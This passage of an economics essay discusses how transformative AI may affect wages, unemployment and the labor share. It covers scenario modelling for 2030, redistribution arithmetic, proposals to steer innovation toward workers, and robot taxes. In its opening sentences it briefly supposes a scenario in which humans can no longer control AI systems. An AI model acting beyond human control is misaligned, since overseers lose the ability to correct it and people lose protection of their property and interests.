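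This would protect only people who own something, so a government would first have to give land or energy rights to everyone else. It also depends on AI systems respecting human property, even though the scenario starts with humans unable to control them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this assumption in a footnote. Scarcity may also be further off than it seems, since by their figures humanity uses only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun.

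### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues study a much nearer future. Their model divides American workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The rest, such as construction workers and electricians, do work that AI doesn't directly affect before 2030 in the model.

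The model includes both routes to unemployment from the 2017 chapter. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Those workers' wages adjust slowly, closing half the gap to the market-clearing level each year, and employers lay off workers they don't want to employ at the current wage. The unemployed must look for work, mostly in occupations they don't know. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages fall slowly, and don't derive this from the effects of pay on morale or shirking.

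By 2030, firms use AI for 4 percent of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one, raising productivity on that work by about 35, 57 and 120 percent respectively. In the modest scenario, AI does half of this work without a person, and one new human task appears for every two that it automates. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent without a person, no new human tasks appear, and displaced workers find it much harder to change occupations.

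| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
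| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and say that they are not predictions. In August 2026, they surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers about AI through the model. The typical result, which reflects only what the public expects, was close to the substantial scenario.

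How much AI lowers wages and how much it raises unemployment depend heavily on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages were fully flexible, cognitive workers' wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If the wage gap took about seven years to halve, their wages would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

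The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, politics, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out the main mechanism in Korinek and Stiglitz's account of the Depression, in which laid-off workers spend less and so reduce other people's sales and jobs. Everyone within a group earns the same wage, and workers who change occupation immediately earn as much as experienced workers in the new one. These omissions probably make the extreme scenario look too mild for workers.

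The authors work for Anthropic, which benefits when people expect a lot from AI. They write that the views are their own. They use data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's own AI, to estimate how much work AI already affects. Readers can change the main assumptions in an online version of the model, which makes the conflict of interest less of a problem.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

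The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* that enough growth can make up for the falling labor share in the extreme scenario. Suppose that without AI the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, GDP will be about 34 percent larger after ten years than it would have been, and labor's share can fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group lose anything. With 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

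Korinek and colleagues also find that total labor income in their extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Labor receives about 45 percent of income instead of about 60 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) calls this result the central point of his own work.

The arithmetic is right, but the near-equality depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. If it grew by only 1 percent, labor would receive 41.2 percent of an economy that was 21.3 percent larger. That is about 0.50 of the economy's size without AI, compared with 0.60 before, so workers as a group would be about a sixth poorer than without AI. If investors supplied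 unlimited capital at the old return, workers would be about a sixth richer.

The total also hides large losses. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, and workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Paying electricians a third more does not help an accountant who loses a job. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive group's income would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's total gain is almost three times the group's loss, so it is large enough to cover this.

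Collecting it would be harder than that ratio suggests. If GDP without AI is set at 100, capital owners would receive 40 without AI and about 73 in the extreme scenario. The paper's figures for depreciation and returns imply that about 10 of the extra 33 replaces worn-out equipment and another 13 is the ordinary return on additional capital. Only about 10 comes from a higher rate of return, which is the closest thing here to a windfall. Cognitive workers lose about 12, so even a tax that took the whole windfall would not quite compensate them, and in this model the higher return also attracts the extra capital. Some of the money would probably have to come from the workers whose wages rose.

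Compensating workers becomes much harder if AI replaces many people without being much better than they are. In one such case, with capital slow to expand, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

Tabarrok accepts that total labor income doesn't protect every worker, but thinks adjustment will be easier than Korinek and colleagues suggest. A retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse, because a young person can choose nursing instead. He concedes that this won't help much by 2030, though it matters over ten years. He also proposes taxing consumption more and wages less. If labor's share of income were 45 percent, shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from wages to consumption would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP, because owners of capital would pay more of the total tax. But a wage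 tax cut wouldn't help people without wages, and much of it would go to people in occupations where pay had already risen.

Tabarrok points out that governments have paid large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Both payments were temporary and well below 9 percent. Britain's payments also show how much politics matters, since they went to a powerful group and not to the people who had been enslaved.

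### Unemployment and the labor share in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). It had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October, and in October it was only 2.6 percent among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). These figures show no sign of mass technological unemployment.

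These figures are less reassuring than they look. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work bought slightly less. None of this shows that AI was responsible, since retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force.

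The data cannot yet show which of the three scenarios is closest to reality, because Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the differences between them appear after 2027.

The labor share is harder to interpret than the unemployment rate because economists measure it in several ways. The model's 60 percent is a conventional value, not a current measurement. Measures that count only employees' pay and benefits give a lower number than those that also count part of self-employed people's income as pay for their work. The result also depends on whether total income includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. A figure below 60 percent is therefore not evidence that AI has already reduced labor's share. But a fall of four percentage points within one series by 2030, as in the substantial scenario, would be nearly as large as the decline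 over the four decades after 1980.

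## Steering innovation toward workers, and when to stop

Taxes and transfers compensate people after a technology has cost them income. Governments, companies and unions can also try steering, or influencing which technologies people develop. Korinek and Stiglitz return to this idea several times in their 2017 chapter, and they later wrote a separate paper about it.

### The case for steering in the 2017 chapter

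Korinek and Stiglitz give high-frequency trading as an example of an innovation that is profitable but can leave society worse off. A firm that trades a fraction of a second before its rivals can make a lot of money, much of it at other traders' expense. Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that if governments can't move enough money from winners to losers, changing the technology may be the next best option.

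Innovators have the most reason to save on whatever is expensive. A carbon tax would therefore draw research toward saving energy and away from saving labor, and the government could spend the revenue on wage subsidies. A tax on capital, or an end to the tax deduction for interest, would encourage innovators to get more out of each machine instead of replacing workers. Korinek and Stiglitz don't estimate how strongly research would respond. A capital tax could also reduce workers' wages by more than they gain from it.

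The market may itself steer some innovation toward workers. If wages make up 60 of every 100 in costs, an invention that cuts labor needs by a tenth saves 6. If wages make up only 20, the same invention saves 2, while one that cuts capital needs by a tenth saves 8. Replacing workers becomes less profitable as labor's share of costs falls, which should slow the fall. Korinek and Stiglitz take this idea from models of the 1960s, but they don't rely on it. The mechanism is stable only if capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other, and AI may make substitution easy. Once machines can almost fully replace people, the remaining wages might also be large enough to make full replacement worthwhile.

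### A planner who cannot transfer income

Korinek and Stiglitz turned these remarks into a model in *Steering Technological Progress* (2020). They revised the paper several times before the NBER issued it as a working paper in March 2026.

The model has a planner, a stand-in for a government that wants to raise total well-being. In the basic version, the planner can't transfer income and can only choose the technology, which determines what each kind of labor and capital earns. The planner adjusts the technology until

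Σ θ_i · u′(c_i) · Δ_i = 0,

where Δ_i is the change in group i's earnings from one more step, u′(c_i) is how much an extra dollar is worth to that group, and θ_i is the weight the planner gives it. An extra dollar matters more to poor people. If it is worth twice as much to them as to the rich, a planner who weights both groups equally will take 1.50 from the rich to give the poor 1.

Firms adopt whatever adds most to output, so the government has to tax or subsidize technologies to make firms choose as the planner would. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) write the tax as

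τ = −Σ_h F_hA · Cov(u′(c_i), ℓ_ih).

Here F_hA is how much the technology raises the earnings of one unit of input h, such as unskilled labor or capital, and ℓ_ih is the amount of h that group i owns. The covariance is positive if the people who most need money own more of the input than others. A technology that raises the pay of unskilled labor is therefore subsidized, and one that lowers it is taxed. A version with many goods also counts price changes, so it favors technologies that lower the prices of things poor people buy, which takes account of Cowen's point about cheap phones.

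Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in an older draft, apply the model to automation. Output is

F = (K/A)^A · (L/(1−A))^(1−A),

where A is the fraction of tasks that capital does. Owners of capital receive the fraction A of output, and workers receive the rest. If 40 percent of inputs are capital (K = 0.4 and L = 0.6), output is highest when capital does 40 percent of the tasks, and firms left alone choose exactly that. The formula gives these results:

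| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| 20% | 0.913 | 0.730 | 0.183 |
| 10% | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.080 |

Automating 30 percent of tasks instead of 40 reduces output by about 2 percent but raises workers' income by 14 percent. Because output barely changes near its peak, cutting automation by a single percentage point, to 39 percent, reduces output by only 0.02 percent and raises workers' income by 1.6 percent. The loss of output grows quickly with further cuts. Below about 17 percent, less automation makes workers worse off too, so even a planner who cared only about workers wouldn't ban automation.

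The same example shows when transfers are better than steering. Reducing automation from 40 to 30 percent of tasks takes 0.106 from owners and gives workers 0.085, or about 80 cents for each dollar owners give up. Over the next ten points, workers receive only about 40 cents per dollar. Korinek and Stiglitz added costly transfers to the model in the 2025 draft. The planner then combines steering and transfers until an extra dollar for workers costs the same either way. In this example, the planner automates 35 percent of tasks if transfers waste 20 cents on the dollar, and 27 percent if they waste 50 cents. If transfers wasted nothing, the planner would not steer the technology at all.

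These figures assume a fixed amount of capital, which makes steering look better than it is. Cutting automation to 30 percent lowers the return on capital by about 27 percent, so over time people would build less capital or invest in other countries.

### Why a more productive worker can earn less

A planner who wants to help workers can't simply favor tools that make them more productive, because such tools can lower their earnings if demand responds too little to price. Suppose taxi drivers each give 10 rides a day at $10, and an app lets each of them give 12. Passengers won't take 20 percent more rides unless the price falls. If demand is inelastic, so that a 1 percent price cut brings in only 0.5 percent more rides, the price has to drop to $6.94, and a driver's daily takings fall from $100 to $83. If a 1 percent cut brings in 2 percent more rides, the price only drops to $9.13, and takings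 rise to $110.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest in the 2021 draft that inelastic demand lowered drivers' pay when ride-hailing arrived, but pay more likely fell because apps let almost anyone with a car compete. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. Inelastic demand would not explain so many new jobs. In slides for the steering paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) praise Google Maps for letting millions of people earn money as drivers, and contrast it with Waymo's self-driving cars. The new drivers did gain, but established drivers' knowledge of the streets lost much of its value.

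Higher productivity can also lower pay across a whole economy. In a version of the model where capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, workers and capital owners each start with 0.50 of an output of 1. If workers become 50 percent more productive, output rises to 1.2, but wages fall to 0.48 because labor is now plentiful relative to capital. If capital becomes 50 percent more productive instead, wages rise to 0.72. Whether an innovation is worker-enhancing therefore depends on how it changes the demand for human work.

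### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by what they do to tasks. A technology can make workers better at their existing tasks, make machines better at theirs, take tasks away from workers, let less skilled people do experts' tasks, or create new tasks for people. They argue that only the last of these is unambiguously good for workers, because it makes new human skills valuable without making old ones worthless. Their hypothetical examples include an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

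The planner's test can settle some cases that this classification leaves open. A tool that lets novices do experts' work helps some workers and hurts others, so Acemoglu and colleagues call its effect ambiguous. Korinek and Stiglitz's planner would add up the gains and losses, giving more weight to those of poorer workers, and might well subsidize the tool. The planner would also value some new tasks less. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the new work in the United States after 1980 was professional, technical or managerial, so many of the factory and clerical workers whom automation had displaced could not get it.

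Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what the term means. Gans, who co-edited the volume containing the 2017 chapter, points out that education, like AI, lets more people do what only a few could do before. Once schools taught everyone to read and write, those skills became less valuable to the people who already had them, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans thinks a case for intervention should start with something the market fails to price.

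In the 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz model firms that choose how specialized to make their jobs. Specialized workers produce more, but they are harder to replace and can bargain for higher pay, so firms make jobs less specialized than would be most productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. This can raise profits even if output falls, because shareholders keep a larger share of that output.

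Displaced workers' difficulties in finding other work may be another reason to tax automation. *Inefficient Automation* (2022) criticizes earlier research, including Korinek and Stiglitz's, for leaving out these difficulties and treating such a tax only as a way to trade efficiency for equality.

These arguments meet Cochrane's demand for a market failure more directly than the basic planner model does. In that model, firms already choose the technology that maximizes output, and the only problem is that the government can't redistribute the proceeds.

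### Can anyone predict what an innovation will do?

Gans also objects that a technology's consequences are hard to predict. This problem is serious enough that supporters of steering judge two nearly identical devices differently. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that augmented-reality devices could help workers by guiding the less skilled through complicated jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a camera-equipped helmet that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs, and treat it as a clear case of a tool that destroys the value of mechanics' skills.

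Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better alongside people than in place of them in many jobs, partly because it isn't reliable enough to work alone. As reliability improves, a tool that assists workers may start to replace them, even if nobody designed it to.

Korinek and Stiglitz concede that steering is hardest for the most fundamental innovations, but argue that people often have a sense of who will gain and lose, and that innovators may know even if policymakers don't. Katya Klinova and Korinek proposed in 2021 that companies compare how much demand for labor an AI system would create with how much it would displace. But a company that expects to pay a tax on replacing workers has a reason to make its assessment optimistic.

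A more promising reply is that governments could commit in advance to measures that take effect only once an innovation's impact is clear. Innovators would then have to predict the impact themselves and bear the consequences of being wrong. However, someone would still have to separate the innovation's effect on wages from everything else that affects them. Governments would also have to keep their promise once the technology had rich and powerful owners.

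Broader policies require less foresight. Acemoglu argues in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that the market is best at experimenting with new methods, but that the overall direction of technology can still be wrong. This favors changing general incentives over judging inventions one by one. Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments tax labor more heavily than any other input, which encourages firms to use less of it, and they recommend lowering taxes on labor. Lower labor taxes don't require a forecast for any particular invention, but they are an imprecise way to steer innovation.

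Governments can also steer innovation through what they buy. They paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, and 92 percent of spending on schools comes from public funds. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of American hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Public money can change which technology hospitals adopt, but officials may not be able to identify which tools will raise demand for nurses. In the 2017 chapter, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest the more direct approach of having governments create more jobs in health and education and pay better wages for them.

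### Taxing robots

Korinek and Stiglitz include a simple robot tax in the 2025 draft. Robots do the same work as people, each costs a fixed amount to use, and workers receive the tax revenue. The table applies this to the square-root economy used earlier, with 100 units each of capital and human labor, and shows the tax that gives workers the highest income.

| | Robots | Wage | Workers' income, including revenue | Capital owners' income |
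|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Robots cost 0.40, no tax | 56 | 0.40 | 40 | 62.5 |
| Robots cost 0.40, tax of 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Robots cost 0.10, no tax | 2,400 | 0.10 | 10 | 250 |
| Robots cost 0.10, tax of 0.10 | 525 | 0.20 | 72.5 | 125 |

When robots are only slightly cheaper than people, workers do best if the tax keeps robots out altogether. When robots are very cheap, both workers and capital owners do better with taxed robots than with none, even though the tax is wasteful because it costs owners 125 and gives workers only 62.5. As in the automation example, the amount of capital is fixed, so the table leaves out the investment that the tax would discourage.

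Other economists favor a temporary or shrinking tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. This result assumes that younger people can choose work that machines don't do, so the case for ending the tax is weaker if AI spreads to that work too. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also conclude that a government that cares about inequality should tax robots, but that the best rate may fall as automation deepens. A general tax on capital, such as Growiec and colleagues favor, at least avoids having to define a robot.

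In 2018 South Korea tried something similar to a robot tax when it cut its tax credit for automation from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. The affected industries installed fewer robots, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that is critical of robot taxes. Firms seem to respond to such incentives, but a fall in installations doesn't show that workers gained.

### When steering stops working

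In the last row of the robot table, workers receive 20 from wages and 52.5 from the tax. The tax still raises wages, but it now mostly redistributes income. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find a similar shift in their wider model. As technology reduces the value of labor, the benefits of steering rise up to a critical threshold and then fall, and the best policy moves toward more redistribution.

Two forces produce this result. As wages fall, transfers grow and become more wasteful, so raising wages instead becomes more useful. But when labor is worth little, even a large percentage increase in wages adds little income. In an invented example, workers need an income of 60, and transfers make up whatever wages don't cover. The last unit transferred wastes 20 percent when transfers total 20, 30 percent when they total 30, and so on. Steering innovation can raise wages by 10 percent. If wages are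 60, workers need no transfers, so steering avoids no waste. If wages are 30, steering adds 3 to wages and avoids about 0.9 of waste. If wages are 10, it adds only 1 and avoids about 0.5.

The model gives no date for the threshold. As labor loses value, Korinek and Stiglitz want steering to focus less on productivity and more on human well-being. In the 2021 draft, they also conclude that the larger a basic income is, the more a planner should care whether technology makes jobs meaningful and pleasant. Firms in that draft's model ignore these qualities because people work the same amount whatever the job is like. Real workers can turn down unpleasant jobs, so employers have some reason to improve them.

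Eventually it may be better to let work disappear. Korinek and Juelfs find in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that a planner would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek argues for steering now to gain time, while building institutions for an economy that needs less labor. One proposal is a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other than labor.

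The two parts of this plan conflict because cutting taxes on labor would reduce government revenue, while supporting people who can't earn a living will require more of it. Korinek and Lockwood summarize today's standard advice as relying mainly on taxes on labor earnings and consumption, but they warn that the taxes that now fund governments may become irrelevant one after another as AI transforms the economy. A wage tax raises less as labor income shrinks. Owners of capital still pay a consumption tax when they spend, but it raises little relative to the size of the economy if they reinvest most of their income or if AI systems use most of what the economy produces.

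That would leave governments with capital itself to tax, which could discourage investment. Public ownership stakes in AI companies, another option Korinek lists, would give governments a claim on profits even if the other owners didn't spend theirs. But governments would have to acquire the stakes, and the price rises once investors expect AI to replace most labor.
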